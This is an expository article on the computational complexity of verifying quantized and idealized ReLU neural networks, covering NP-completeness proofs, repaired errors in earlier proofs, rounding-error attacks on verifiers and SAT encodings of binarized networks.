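# The computational complexity of verifying quantized neural networks bit by bit

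## What a quantized network computes and what it means to verify it

A neural network is a function built from layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by learned weights, adds learned constants called biases, and applies a simple nonlinear function, most often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Engineers usually train networks in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic. They often then convert the numbers to short integers to save memory and time on the device that runs the network, a step called quantization. A quantized network stores each weight and intermediate value in a few bits and rounds after every layer. Tesla's Autopilot Hardware 3.0, for example, runs 8-bit networks.

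To verify a neural network is to try to prove that it has some property on every input in a range. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2021), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks*, point out that most verification methods work on an idealized network that computes in exact real arithmetic, without rounding. Bit-precise verification deals with the function that the deployed network computes in integer arithmetic. How much harder this makes the problem depends on which properties one allows and, less obviously, on how one encodes the number of bits.

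### The fixed-point layer

Henzinger and colleagues define a quantized layer neuron by neuron. A neuron with integer inputs x₁, …, xₘ, integer weights w₁, …, wₘ and an integer bias b computes its output y in three steps:

1. Weighted sum: s = w₁x₁ + … + wₘxₘ + b
2. Bit-shift: r = ⌊s / 2^k⌋
3. Clamp: y = max(0, min(2^N − 1, r))

The integer weights represent fractions. With k = 6, a weight of 90 represents 90/64, or 1.40625, and the bit-shift divides out the common factor of 64. The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down to an integer, although the accompanying text describes this step as rounding to the nearest value. The clamp is a ReLU with an upper limit. For N = 8, it limits every result to the range 0 to 255, so the next layer can use it as an 8-bit number.

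The sum needs more bits than the numbers being multiplied. The product of two 8-bit numbers can take 16 bits, and adding up many products takes a few more. Henzinger and colleagues show that 2n + log₂(m) + 1 bits are enough to add m products of n-bit numbers without overflow, which occurs when a result is too large for its register. Hardware usually keeps the sum in a 32-bit register, so the first step is exact and any errors come from the other two.

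For a quantized neuron with weights 90 and −45, bias 20, k = 6 and N = 8, the idealized counterpart divides the same sum by 64 and applies an ordinary ReLU, with no rounding and no upper bound.

| Inputs (x₁, x₂) | Weighted sum | Sum divided by 64 | Idealized output | 8-bit output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (100, 36) | 7,400 | 115.63 | 115.63 | 115 |
| (100, 37) | 7,355 | 114.92 | 114.92 | 114 |
| (200, 10) | 17,570 | 274.53 | 274.53 | 255 |
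| (10, 40) | −880 | −13.75 | 0 | 0 |

The two neurons agree only in the last row, so proving that one has a property does not prove that the other has it. For example, when x₁ is 100 and x₂ lies between 36 and 37, the idealized neuron's output stays above 114, since it never drops below 114.92. The 8-bit neuron violates this property because it returns exactly 114 at (100, 37). Conversely, the 8-bit neuron's output never exceeds 255 on any input, but the idealized neuron's output does at (200, 10).

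Other designs round at different points in the computation. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) uses a more general definition, in which an arithmetic consists of a set of representable numbers, a rounding rule and an overflow rule. Both rules apply after every addition and multiplication. The same weights can give different functions under different arithmetics, so stating a bit-precise question requires specifying the arithmetic as well as the network.

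### Properties and counterexamples

A property to verify is an implication: for every input x, if x meets the input condition, then the output y = f(x) meets the output condition. For robustness, the input condition could be that each pixel of x differs by at most some ε from the corresponding pixel in a given image of a handwritten 3. The output condition is then that the network's score for "3" is still the highest.

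An implication of this kind fails exactly when some input meets the input condition but its output violates the output condition. Such an input is a counterexample, and looking for one is a reachability problem. Alsmann and colleagues define an instance of this problem as a network, a condition on inputs and a condition on outputs, and ask whether some input that meets the input condition produces an output that meets the output condition. To check a property, one therefore uses an output condition that describes the outputs the property forbids. For the handwritten 3, these are the outputs in which some other digit scores at least as high as 3, so the check splits into nine reachability problems, one for each other digit.

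The conditions can be written in either of two languages. A linear specification is a list of linear inequalities that must all hold, such as y₁ − y₂ ≥ 0 and y₁ ≤ 200. A bit-vector specification treats each number as a string of bits. It consists of equalities between strings, joined with "and" and "not", where the strings can be combined by bitwise AND, OR and NOT. It can therefore constrain individual bits, as in "y AND 00000001 = 00000000", which means that y is even. No list of linear inequalities on y alone can express this, because the values of y that satisfy such a list always form an unbroken interval. The bit-vector language, however, has no built-in addition or "less than".

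### NP, PSPACE and NEXPTIME

Complexity theory classifies yes-or-no problems by how the worst-case time or memory needed to solve them grows with the size of the instance. Three classes matter for quantized networks.

NP contains the problems in which every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a program can check in polynomial time. Both the certificate's length and the checking time must grow at most like a fixed power of the instance size. The standard example is satisfiability, which asks whether a formula made of true-or-false variables joined by "and", "or" and "not" can be made true by some choice of values. A choice that makes the formula true is a certificate.

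PSPACE contains the problems that a program can solve using a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. The standard example is deciding whether a quantified Boolean formula is true. Each variable in such a formula has a "for all" or a "there exists", and their order matters. "For all u there exists e such that e = u" is true because e may depend on u, but "there exists e such that for all u, e = u" is false. A program can evaluate a formula by trying each value of the outermost variable in turn and reusing the same scratch memory, which takes little space but possibly a lot of time.

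NEXPTIME is defined like NP, except that the certificate and the time for checking it may both be exponential in the instance size. A typical problem is satisfiability with explicit dependencies, where the formula lists which "for all" variables each existential variable may depend on. In an ordinary quantified formula, an existential variable may depend on all the "for all" variables to its left. For example, suppose e₁ may depend only on u₁, e₂ may depend only on u₂, and the formula requires e₁ and e₂ to differ exactly when u₁ and u₂ are both true. No choice of e₁ and e₂ satisfies this formula, but if e₂ could depend on both u₁ and u₂, we could keep e₁ false and set e₂ to "u₁ and u₂". A certificate is a table with the value of each existential variable in every case it depends on, and with n "for all" variables such a table can have 2^n rows. Fröhlich, Kovásznai and Biere use both kinds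 of quantified formula as reference points for the hardness of bit-vector logic in *More on the Complexity of Quantifier-Free Fixed-Size Bit-Vector Logics*.

Theorists compare problems using reductions. A reduction from problem A to problem B is a polynomial-time translation that turns each instance of A into an instance of B with the same answer, so any fast method for B yields a fast method for A. A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it, and complete if it also belongs to the class. Hardness sets only a lower bound on a problem's difficulty, so a problem known just to be PSPACE-hard may be much harder than the problems in PSPACE. Showing that it belongs to PSPACE would supply the upper bound.

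NP is contained in PSPACE, which is contained in NEXPTIME. NP and NEXPTIME are provably different. Most theorists expect NP and PSPACE to be different too, but nobody has proved it, so a PSPACE-hard problem is harder than everything in NP only if that expectation is right. These classes describe difficulty on the worst instances of each size, so a solver may still do well on the networks people care about.

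### Finding a counterexample and proving there is none

When researchers call neural network verification NP-complete, they mean the reachability problem, which asks whether a counterexample exists. Proving that a property holds on every input is the opposite problem, and it belongs to coNP, the class in which every "no" has a short certificate. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) proves completeness results for both problems, using ReLU networks that take one number between 0 and 1 and have at most four neurons in each hidden layer. For these networks, it is NP-complete to decide whether some input gives the output 0, and coNP-complete to decide whether every input gives an output of at least ½.

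A program that correctly decides whether a counterexample exists also decides whether none exists, so the two questions take essentially the same running time. They differ in the evidence available for their answers. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network once, but there is in general no comparably short evidence that no counterexample exists, unless NP and coNP are equal, which few theorists believe. PSPACE does not have this asymmetry, because the negation of a PSPACE problem is also in PSPACE.

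### How large is an instance?

All these classes measure the computing resources needed relative to the size of the instance, which is the number of symbols it takes to write down the network, the two conditions and, where it is a separate part of the input, the bit-width. A width of n bits adds about n symbols to the instance if it is written in unary, and about log n if it is written in binary. By the measure that Fröhlich and colleagues use for binary, ⌈log₂(n + 1)⌉ + 1, a width of 8 takes 5 symbols and a width of 1,000 takes 11, compared with 8 and 1,000 in unary.

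This choice of encoding can move a problem from one complexity class to another. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) gives an example in which the number that matters is a count of rounds instead of the width. The output of a small ReLU network is fed back in as its next input, and the problem is to decide whether the values can enter a target region within T rounds. This is NP-complete if T is given in unary and NEXPTIME-complete if T is given in binary. The networks are of the same kind in both cases, but T can be exponentially large in the number of binary digits used to write it. With no limit on the number of rounds, the problem is undecidable.

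The bit-width has a similar effect. If an instance encodes the width in binary, a single input value can be exponentially longer than the instance itself, so writing out a counterexample can take exponential time. Henzinger and colleagues proved that verification with bit-vector specifications is PSPACE-hard in this setting.

Alsmann and colleagues see a use for both the binary and unary conventions. A trained network may come with a recommended width, written as an ordinary decimal number, which is as compact as binary. If the network is already implemented on its hardware, the width corresponds to physical registers, and unary is the fairer measure. The choice makes no difference for any single 8-bit network, because the lengths of the two encodings diverge only as the width grows.

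### Why the idealized answer cannot stand in

Verifying the idealized network isn't enough, because even tiny rounding errors can make the running network violate a property that the verifier has proved. Jia and Rinard (2020) showed this for ordinary 32-bit floating-point networks in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*. They attacked MIPVerify, a complete verifier, which is designed to either prove a property or return a counterexample. They darkened test images until the verifier only just certified them as robust, took the nearby image that came closest to changing the network's decision, and randomly changed its pixels by around 10⁻⁷. They used 32 images from each of two standard collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR10 (small colour photographs), and five ways of computing the same convolution in the software library PyTorch. In 82 of the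 320 cases, the attack produced an image that the running network misclassified although the verifier had ruled this out. One fast GPU method with larger rounding errors accounted for 32 of those 82 cases.

These images were at the edge of what the verifier would certify, so 82 in 320 is not an estimate of how often certificates fail in practice. MIPVerify also relies on a solver that uses floating-point arithmetic, so it is hard to tell how much the failures come from the network's rounding and how much from the solver's.

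Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, removed that ambiguity by attacking a certifier that computes in exact fractions and has a formal proof of correctness for networks in real arithmetic. The certifier conservatively bounds how fast the network's outputs can change as the input moves, but the bound is not always loose enough to cover the network's rounding error. Murray found false certificates for all three 32-bit image classifiers, at perturbation sizes between roughly 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. With 16-bit floating point, the sizes rose to between 4 × 10⁻⁴ and 9 × 10⁻³.

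Those perturbations are far too small to worry a user, and at the usual certification sizes (0.141 to 0.3), Murray's search refuted no certificate for an ordinary test image. Murray then tampered with the model by adding a bias of one million to every neuron of the last hidden layer and subtracting its effect in the output layer. This makes almost no difference in exact arithmetic but causes large rounding errors in 32-bit arithmetic. The altered MNIST model's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still passed 9,549 of 10,000 test images. For 24 of these, Murray found a differently classified image within the certified distance. On CIFAR-10, the same change let Murray refute 370 certificates, 7.9% of those issued. Both counts are lower bounds, because the search can miss counterexamples. Real-arithmetic certificates therefore seem to be fine for honestly trained 32-bit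 models, but only because their rounding errors happen to be small, which the certifier never checks.

Analysing the program code itself would close the gap in principle. But when Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, ran eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code, the verifiers on average gave a correct verdict for 11% of them and a wrong one for 3%.

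That hope is even weaker for quantized networks. Rounding to the nearest 32-bit floating-point number changes a value of ordinary size by at most about 6 parts in 100 million, whereas the bit-shift in an 8-bit layer can discard nearly one unit out of 255 at every neuron, and some networks gain or lose robustness when only the number of bits changes. Integers do have the advantage that their sums come out the same in any order, as long as nothing overflows. Floating-point sums depend on the order of the additions, which is why Jia and Rinard had to attack each of the five PyTorch methods separately. They list quantization among the possible remedies because a verifier can model the integer arithmetic exactly, so its result applies to the network that actually runs.

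## Why verifying an idealized ReLU network is NP-complete

The standard form of the reachability problem concerns an idealized network with rational weights and real-valued inputs, and both conditions are linear specifications. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett, Dill and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the verifier of that name, claimed that this problem is NP-complete. The claim is true, but the proofs of membership in NP and of NP-hardness each contain a mistake. Sälzer and Lange repaired both proofs in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021). Their expanded version, *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022), covers more kinds of network.

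### With the ReLUs fixed, a linear program remains

A ReLU neuron adds a bias to a weighted sum of its inputs to get z, then outputs y = max(0, z). *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) describes this as a choice between two linear cases: z ≤ 0 and y = 0, or z > 0 and y = z. The neuron is inactive in the first case and active in the second. An activation pattern has one bit per ReLU, 1 for active and 0 for inactive. The choice between cases is the network's only nonlinearity, so if we fix the pattern, every neuron computes a weighted sum of the network's inputs plus a constant.

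A linear program is a list of linear equations and inequalities over real-valued variables. Solving it means finding values that satisfy the whole list, or establishing that there are none, and algorithms that do this in polynomial time have existed for decades. Sälzer and Lange use them to show that reachability is in NP:

1. Guess an activation pattern.
2. Replace each active ReLU by the identity, which gives the equation y = z, and each inactive ReLU by zero, which gives y = 0.
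3. Add the inequality z ≥ 0 for each active ReLU and z ≤ 0 for each inactive one.
4. Add the input and output conditions, and solve the resulting linear program.

Without step 3, the linear program could treat a neuron as inactive even though its sum is 5, and return an input on which the actual network behaves differently. Step 3 requires the sums to match the guessed pattern, so every solution describes a real run of the network. Conversely, if some input meets both conditions, the pattern it produces leads to a solvable program. A sum of exactly zero fits both cases, which is harmless because the output is zero either way.

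Suppose a network has one input x and two hidden neurons, ReLU(½ − x) and ReLU(x − ½), and its output y is their sum. We ask whether some x between 0 and 1 gives y = ½. Each hidden neuron can be active or inactive, so there are four patterns to try.

| First ReLU | Second ReLU | What the pattern requires | Output y | Solution with y = ½ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | x = ½ | 0 | none |
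| active | inactive | x ≤ ½ | ½ − x | x = 0 |
| inactive | active | x ≥ ½ | x − ½ | x = 1 |
| inactive | inactive | x = ½ | 0 | none |

Each row is an easy linear program, but no single linear program could replace the table. The solutions of a linear program form a convex set, so every point on the line segment between two solutions is also a solution. Here, 0 and 1 are solutions, but the points between them are not.

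The program in step 4 has one variable for each input and neuron and a few constraints per neuron, so its size is proportional to that of the instance. Real computers cannot guess, so a deterministic version of these steps may have to try all 2^n patterns of a network with n ReLUs.

In their 2022 version, Sälzer and Lange extend the argument from ReLUs to any activation function made of finitely many linear pieces, such as a clamp, which has three. They guess which piece each neuron is on. They also show that the problem stays in NP when the conditions combine linear inequalities with "or" and "not", because one can guess both the pattern and which side of each "or" holds. They also consider turning each bit of the pattern into a variable that must be 0 or 1, which makes the whole problem a mixed-integer linear program. That translation needs a known limit on the size of every neuron's sum,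 and such limits are only guaranteed if the input condition bounds every input.

### The certificate is the pattern

Katz and colleagues used the obvious certificate for a "yes" answer, the input itself. They guess an input, run the network on it and check both conditions. This takes time polynomial in the sizes of the network and the input, but membership in NP also requires the input's length to be polynomial in the size of the instance. They gave no reason why it should be. A real number can have infinitely many digits, and even a fraction can have a numerator and denominator far longer than the description of the network. Sälzer and Lange point out that without some bound on the input's length, the argument does not even show that a program could confirm every "yes" instance by searching long enough.

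An activation pattern avoids the difficulty because it has exactly one bit per ReLU. It also gives the missing bound on the input, because any linear program with rational coefficients that has a solution has one whose size is polynomial in the size of the program. Roughly speaking, one can pick a solution at a corner of the feasible region (or on a lowest-dimensional face, if there are no corners), where enough of the inequalities hold with equality to determine it. Its coordinates are then ratios of determinants. The determinant of an n × n matrix of b-bit integers has at most about n(b + log₂ n) bits, which limits the length of both the numerator and the denominator.

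Whenever a counterexample exists, a short one exists, so the input itself can serve as a certificate. The proof that a short one exists uses the network's activation pattern.

Bournez and colleagues prove the same fact in a slightly different order. They start from an arbitrary real input that reaches the target, record its activation pattern, and replace the input with a short rational solution of the corresponding linear program. Their program expresses every neuron directly in terms of the network's inputs, so they also have to check that the coefficients stay short as the layers are multiplied together, which holds because each layer adds only a limited number of bits. Sälzer and Lange avoid this check by giving each neuron its own variable, so the only coefficients are the original weights.

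### Turning a logical formula into a network

The other half of the proof shows that the problem is NP-hard. In both of their papers, Sälzer and Lange follow Katz and colleagues in reducing from 3-SAT, a restricted form of satisfiability that is NP-complete. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses that must all be true. Each clause joins three literals with "or", and a literal is a variable or its negation.

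The reduction gives the network one input per variable, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. It then builds the network from small parts called gadgets.

| Gadget | What it computes | Its purpose |
|---|---|---|
| NOT | 1 − x | Turns 1 into 0 and 0 into 1 |
| OR | 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃) | Gives 1 if at least one input is 1, and 0 if all are 0 |
| AND | y₁ + … + yₘ | Gives m exactly when all m clauses give 1 |
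| "x is 0 or 1" | ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½ | Gives 0 exactly when x is 0 or 1 |

The ReLU in the OR gadget keeps the result from exceeding 1. Without it, a clause with two true literals would contribute 2 to the final sum and could make up for a clause with no true literals. The last gadget rules out values such as 0.3, which the input condition would allow because it can only confine x to an interval. This gadget is the small network from the earlier table, shifted down by ½.

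For the formula (a or b or c) and (not a or not b or c), for example, the first OR gadget receives a, b and c, and the second receives 1 − a, 1 − b and c. The AND gadget adds their results to give y. Each variable also has its own "0 or 1" gadget. The output condition requires y = 2 and an output of 0 from all three "0 or 1" gadgets.

| (a, b, c) | First clause | Second clause | y | "0 or 1" outputs | Meets the condition? |
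|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0, 0, 0 | yes |
| (1, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0, 0, 0 | no |
| (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0, 0, 0 | no |
| (½, ½, 0) | 1 | 1 | 2 | −½, −½, 0 | no |

The first input is a satisfying assignment. The next two each violate one clause. The last one passes both clauses because a and b each count as half true and half false, but it is not an assignment, and only the "0 or 1" gadgets reject it.

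In general, an input meets the output condition exactly when it encodes a satisfying assignment. Each OR gadget outputs at most 1, so the outputs for m clauses add up to m only if each output is 1. A formula with n variables and m clauses becomes a network with 2n + m ReLUs, and constructing it takes polynomial time, as a reduction requires.

### The gadget that excluded nothing

The second mistake in the original proof was in the "0 or 1" gadget. Katz and colleagues did not insist on exact truth values. They wanted each input to lie within a small distance ε of 0 or 1, and used the gadget

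ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε),

with the requirement that its output lie between 0 and ε. They claimed that this holds only for x close to 0 or close to 1. In fact it holds for every x between 0 and 1, as long as ε is at most ½. With ε = 0.1 and x = 0.5, both ReLUs output 0, which is well within the permitted range.

This breaks the reduction. If every input is ½, every literal is also ½, negated or not, so the three literals of any clause add up to 1.5 and its OR gadget outputs 1. The check therefore succeeds for every 3-SAT formula, including unsatisfiable ones. A lower limit on the output of the gadget for x would have prevented this, since that output is at least ε/2 only when x is within ε/2 of 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange instead changed the function so that exact equality works.

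They report that an extended version of *Reluplex* from 2021 also repaired the gadget, somewhat differently, but still lacked the bound on the size of the input. They found a related error in a 2018 proof by Ruan and colleagues, which in effect treats all negative numbers as "false". This doesn't work with addition, because −3 and −1 would both be false, but adding 2 to each gives −1, which is negative, and 1, which is positive. Neither error casts doubt on the theorem, but they show how easily a proof goes wrong when it treats real numbers as bits.

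### How simple can a hard network be?

The network built from a 3-SAT formula is shallow, and one can simplify it further. Some of its gadgets use neurons without a ReLU, but two ReLUs can replace any such neuron because s = ReLU(s) − ReLU(−s). Networks that use only ReLUs in their hidden layers are therefore just as hard to verify.

One hidden layer and one output are also enough. Sälzer and Lange confine every input to the range from 0 to 1 and merge the gadgets into a single sum. For the two-clause formula, it is

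y = |a − ½| + |b − ½| + |c − ½| − ReLU(1 − a − b − c) − ReLU(a + b − c − 1),

where each absolute value stands for two ReLUs, as before. The three absolute values add up to at most 3/2, and they reach it only if a, b and c are all 0 or 1. The last two terms subtract something whenever a clause fails. So y = 3/2 exactly when the input is a satisfying assignment. The input (1, 0, 0) gives 3/2, while (1, 1, 0) and (½, ½, 0) both give ½. For n variables the target is n/2.

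Since y never exceeds n/2 on these inputs, the output condition is equivalent to y ≥ n/2. The hard problem is then to decide whether the output of a one-layer network reaches a given threshold anywhere in a box. Checking robustness involves much the same problem, so contrived specifications do not explain the hardness.

For any positive rational numbers c and d, reachability stays NP-hard even if every weight and bias in the network is −c, 0 or d. The construction has eight layers and represents "true" by 1/c and "false" by −d/c². With c = d = 1, networks whose only weights and biases are −1, 0 and 1 are already hard to verify, so the hardness does not depend on unusual weights either. If c equals d and the conditions may be arbitrary linear specifications, the problem is NP-hard even when every weight and bias is −c or c.

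The original gadgets use only the values −1, −½, 0, ½ and 1 as weights and biases. Because these values fit into very few bits, Alsmann and colleagues reuse the reduction for quantized networks.

Another variant drops the OR and AND gadgets and expresses the clauses as linear inequalities in the output condition. In the example, these would be a + b + c ≥ 1 and (1 − a) + (1 − b) + c ≥ 1. ReLUs then appear only in the "0 or 1" gadgets, and each of them has a single input. Using ReLUs only to force a choice between two values is therefore enough to make the problem NP-hard.

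Reachability is NP-complete even for narrow networks. Bournez and colleagues show this for networks with four inputs and at most four neurons in each hidden layer, and *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* reduces the number of inputs to one. Unlike the one-layer construction, which needs many inputs, these networks need many layers.

### All the difficulty is in choosing the pattern

Reachability does become solvable in polynomial time if the network has at most k ReLUs, for some fixed k, as Sälzer and Lange note. One can try all 2^k patterns and solve a linear program for each. With 10 ReLUs, that makes 1,024 linear programs, however many inputs and purely linear neurons the network has. The running time stays polynomial even if the number of ReLUs grows with the logarithm of the instance size.

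The exponential part of the idealized problem is choosing the activation pattern, a finite list of yes-or-no decisions about which ReLUs are active. Once the pattern is known, linear programming can search the infinitely many real inputs in polynomial time, even if they have thousands of dimensions.

In the network built from a 3-SAT formula, the activation pattern of the two ReLUs in each variable's gadget indicates whether the variable's input is below or above ½. Because the gadget must output 0, the input must be 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. Choosing an activation pattern therefore amounts to choosing a truth assignment, which the linear program then checks.

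The same view explains why one solvable linear program is enough for a counterexample, while a proof has to rule out every activation pattern in some way.

Many of the 2^n patterns never occur on any input. In a network with one hidden layer and d inputs, each ReLU switches between active and inactive along a hyperplane (a line, if there are two inputs). With n ReLUs, these hyperplanes cut the input space into at most roughly n^d regions, each with its own pattern. For 100 ReLUs and two inputs, that is at most 5,051 regions, compared with 2^100 (about 10^30) conceivable patterns. The exponent grows with the number of layers. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) gives a running time of about n^((ℓ−1)d) for enumeration in a network with ℓ layers, where a single hidden layer counts as ℓ = 2.

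This running time is polynomial if both the depth and the number of inputs are fixed, which is why the narrow hard networks have to be deep. According to *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025), no algorithm can be much faster, even for deciding whether the output is ever positive, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used conjecture that 3-SAT takes exponential time in the number of variables. Enumeration may be practical with two or three inputs, but not for an MNIST image, whose 784 pixels give an exponent of 784.

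The input condition can settle many of the choices in advance. If a neuron's sum is positive for every permitted input, its bit is already known. Katz and colleagues mention an earlier robustness method that restricts inputs to a neighbourhood so small that no ReLU changes state, so a single linear program suffices. Their verifier splits on a ReLU only when necessary, treating the active and inactive cases separately. Branch-and-bound methods also split on activation patterns.

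Katz and colleagues tested this on networks with 300 ReLUs that advise unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions. The deepest chain of nested splits was always well below 300. Verification time still depended heavily on the size of the input region, since a larger region generally leaves more ReLUs undecided. For one test point, proving the same network robust took 6 seconds when each input could change by up to 0.01 and 14,560 seconds (about four hours) when it could change by up to 0.1.

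## Quantized networks of fixed width: still NP-complete, for a different reason

Every counterexample for a quantized network is short because each input entry has a fixed number of bits. An input with d entries of b bits each has exactly b·d bits, which is 6,272 bits for an 8-bit network that reads 784-pixel MNIST images. For an idealized network, we need an argument about activation patterns and linear programs to show that a short counterexample exists whenever there is any counterexample.

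### Guess an input and run the network

Alsmann and colleagues use this fact to show that reachability is in NP when the weights have the same format as the numbers the network computes with:

1. Guess an input.
2. Check that it meets the input condition.
3. Run the network on it, with every rounding and overflow.
4. Check that the result meets the output condition.

Because each weight is assumed to take up b bits, where b is the width, the instance has at least b symbols. The size of the guess and the time for each multiplication are therefore polynomial in the instance size. If the width is instead given as a separate number in binary, it can be exponential in the instance size, and the problem with bit-vector specifications is PSPACE-hard.

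Step 3 only runs the network, so the network can compute any kind of function as long as each operation takes polynomial time. The arithmetic can round up or down, overflow can saturate or wrap around, and the activation function can be a lookup table for a smooth curve. The specification can be a bit-vector formula, because a program can check one against given values by evaluating it from the inside out, in time proportional to the width times the length of the formula. Reachability for quantized networks is therefore NP-complete with both linear specifications (Theorem 5 of Alsmann and colleagues) and bit-vector specifications (Theorem 7). A year earlier, Sälzer, Schwarzentruber and Troquard (2025) had written in *Verifying Quantized Graph Neural Networks is PSPACE-complete* that membership in NP presumably holds for widths in unary.

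### Why the 3-SAT gadgets survive rounding

Alsmann and colleagues prove NP-hardness by reusing the reduction from 3-SAT. Its gadgets rely on exact equalities, which still hold in a fixed-point format with at least one fractional bit because the gadgets only add and subtract their inputs and the constants ½ and 1, so no rounding occurs. To avoid overflow, the format also needs about log₂ n bits for the integer part, since the sum in the AND gadget can reach n for a formula with n clauses.

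The "0 or 1" gadget needs a correction here too. Alsmann and colleagues wrap it in an extra ReLU, and their version outputs 0 at x = ½, which lets ½ pass as a truth value. The gadget

ReLU(½ − ReLU(½ − x) − ReLU(x − ½))

does what they intend: it outputs 0 when x is 0 or 1 and something positive in between, so the theorem stands. In pure integer arithmetic one can leave the gadget out, because there are no other integers between 0 and 1. A bit-vector specification can also replace it, by requiring every bit of x except one to be 0.

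This reduction uses log₂ n bits, so it does not show that verification is hard at any fixed width. In an 8-bit network, the AND gadget would overflow on a formula with a few hundred clauses. A simpler network avoids the problem by giving each clause its own output.

### One linear layer is enough

One example is a network with a single linear layer, no ReLU, and two inputs x and y that must each be 0 or 1. It has one output for each of the clauses (x or y), (x or not y), (not x or y) and (not x or not y), and each output is the number of true literals in its clause. The output condition requires every output to be at least 1.

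| (x, y) | x + y | x + 1 − y | 1 − x + y | 2 − x − y | All at least 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | no |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | no |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | no |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | no |
| (½, ½) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |

No integer input works, because each pair of truth values violates one clause. If x and y can be any real numbers between 0 and 1, the only solution is x = y = 1/2. The conditions on x + y and 2 − x − y force x + y to be 1, and the other two force x and y to be equal.

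The real-valued question is a single linear program. The integer question is an instance of 0/1 integer programming, the problem of deciding whether a list of linear inequalities has a solution in which every variable is 0 or 1. The example has two literals per clause to keep it small, but satisfiability of such formulas can be decided in polynomial time. With three literals per clause, the same kind of layer encodes any 3-SAT formula, so 0/1 integer programming is NP-hard. The real-valued version of those instances is trivial, since setting every input to ½ makes every output 1.5.

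The weights in this layer are −1, 0 or 1, and all the sums lie between −3 and 3, so three-bit signed integers can hold them. Bit-precise verification is therefore NP-hard at a fixed width of three bits, even for a network that never rounds or clamps. All the difficulty comes from restricting the inputs to integers.

Adding a fractional bit would allow the value ½ and change the answer for the four clauses. The general problem would still be no easier, because we can restrict the inputs to 0 and δ, where δ is the smallest step between two representable numbers, and write the same inequalities in units of δ.

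Idealized networks are easy to verify when they have few ReLUs, but verifying quantized networks is NP-hard even without ReLUs. Fixing the activation pattern still leaves an integer program, so the problem is also harder for branch-and-bound solvers.

Quantized networks have a different easy case. If the bit width and the number of inputs are both fixed, one can run the network on every combination of input values. Two 8-bit inputs have 65,536 combinations, however many layers and neurons the network has. This doesn't work for idealized networks, which can be hard to verify even with a single input. The exponential search in the quantized problem is over input values instead of activation patterns.

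### From circuits to one-bit networks

At a fixed width, one can also translate the problem into a satisfiability formula of polynomial size and give it to a SAT solver. Integer arithmetic can be built from logic gates, so the network can be written as a large circuit. The translation adds a variable for each gate's output and a few clauses that relate it to the gate's inputs. For example, an AND gate with inputs p and q and output r becomes the clauses (not r or p), (not r or q) and (r or not p or not q).

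Adding two b-bit numbers takes about 5b gates, and multiplying them takes on the order of b². The bit-shift takes none, because it only discards wires. The formula for a network with W weights therefore grows roughly like W·b², which is polynomial but can still be large. With 8-bit numbers and a 32-bit register for the sum, each weight can require a few hundred gates. A layer that connects 784 pixels to 100 neurons has 78,400 weights, so its circuit can have tens of millions of gates.

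Binarized networks are the smallest case. Their weights are −1 or 1 (some designs also allow 0), and each neuron outputs 1 if its sum is at least 0, and −1 otherwise. *Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification for Binarized Neural Networks* (2026) proves that deciding whether some input makes such a network output 1 is NP-complete. The problem is in NP, again because one can guess an input and run the network. The reduction from satisfiability uses one input per variable and one neuron per clause. For a clause with three literals, a bias of 2 is enough, because the literals add up to −3 if all are false and to at least −1 otherwise, so the neuron's sum is negative only if the clause is false. The weights and activations are reduced to one bit, but the biases remain ordinary integers.

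Reducing the width to one bit makes the formula much simpler. Multiplying by 1 or −1 either keeps a bit or flips it, so a neuron only has to count. With weights 1, −1 and 1 and a bias of 0, it outputs 1 exactly when at least two of "x₁", "not x₂" and "x₃" are true. This is called a cardinality constraint. *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications* (2019) turns "at least c are true" into clauses by using a circuit that sorts the true bits first, then requiring the c-th sorted bit to be true. *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (2020) computes its encoding in one pass over the weights. Writing out the counting as clauses still makes the formula substantially larger, according to *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (2025), and the solver MiniSatCS avoids this by working with the cardinality constraints directly.

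One can also write a binarized network as an integer program, as Kim and Luedtke (2025) do in *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem*. Take a neuron with three weights of 1 and a bias of 0, and write 0 in place of −1. Their constraints for its output z then simplify to

2z ≤ x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≤ 2z + 1.

These are exact as long as every variable is 0 or 1. If z can be a fraction, a single true input allows z = ½ even though the neuron outputs 0. Such loose relaxations often make these programs hard to solve.

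### When inputs have no size limit

Guess-and-evaluate works only if the whole input is short, not just each number in it. A feedforward network takes a fixed number of inputs, but other networks accept graphs or sequences of any size, so a fixed width does not keep the problem in NP for them. The classes below are for deciding whether some input meets the conditions, with a width that is constant or written in unary.

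| Quantized network | Complexity | How large the smallest solution can get |
|---|---|---|
| Feedforward network | NP-complete | b·d bits for d inputs |
| Graph network | PSPACE-complete | a tree of size exponential in the number of layers |
| Graph network with global readout | NEXPTIME-complete | a graph with exponentially many vertices |
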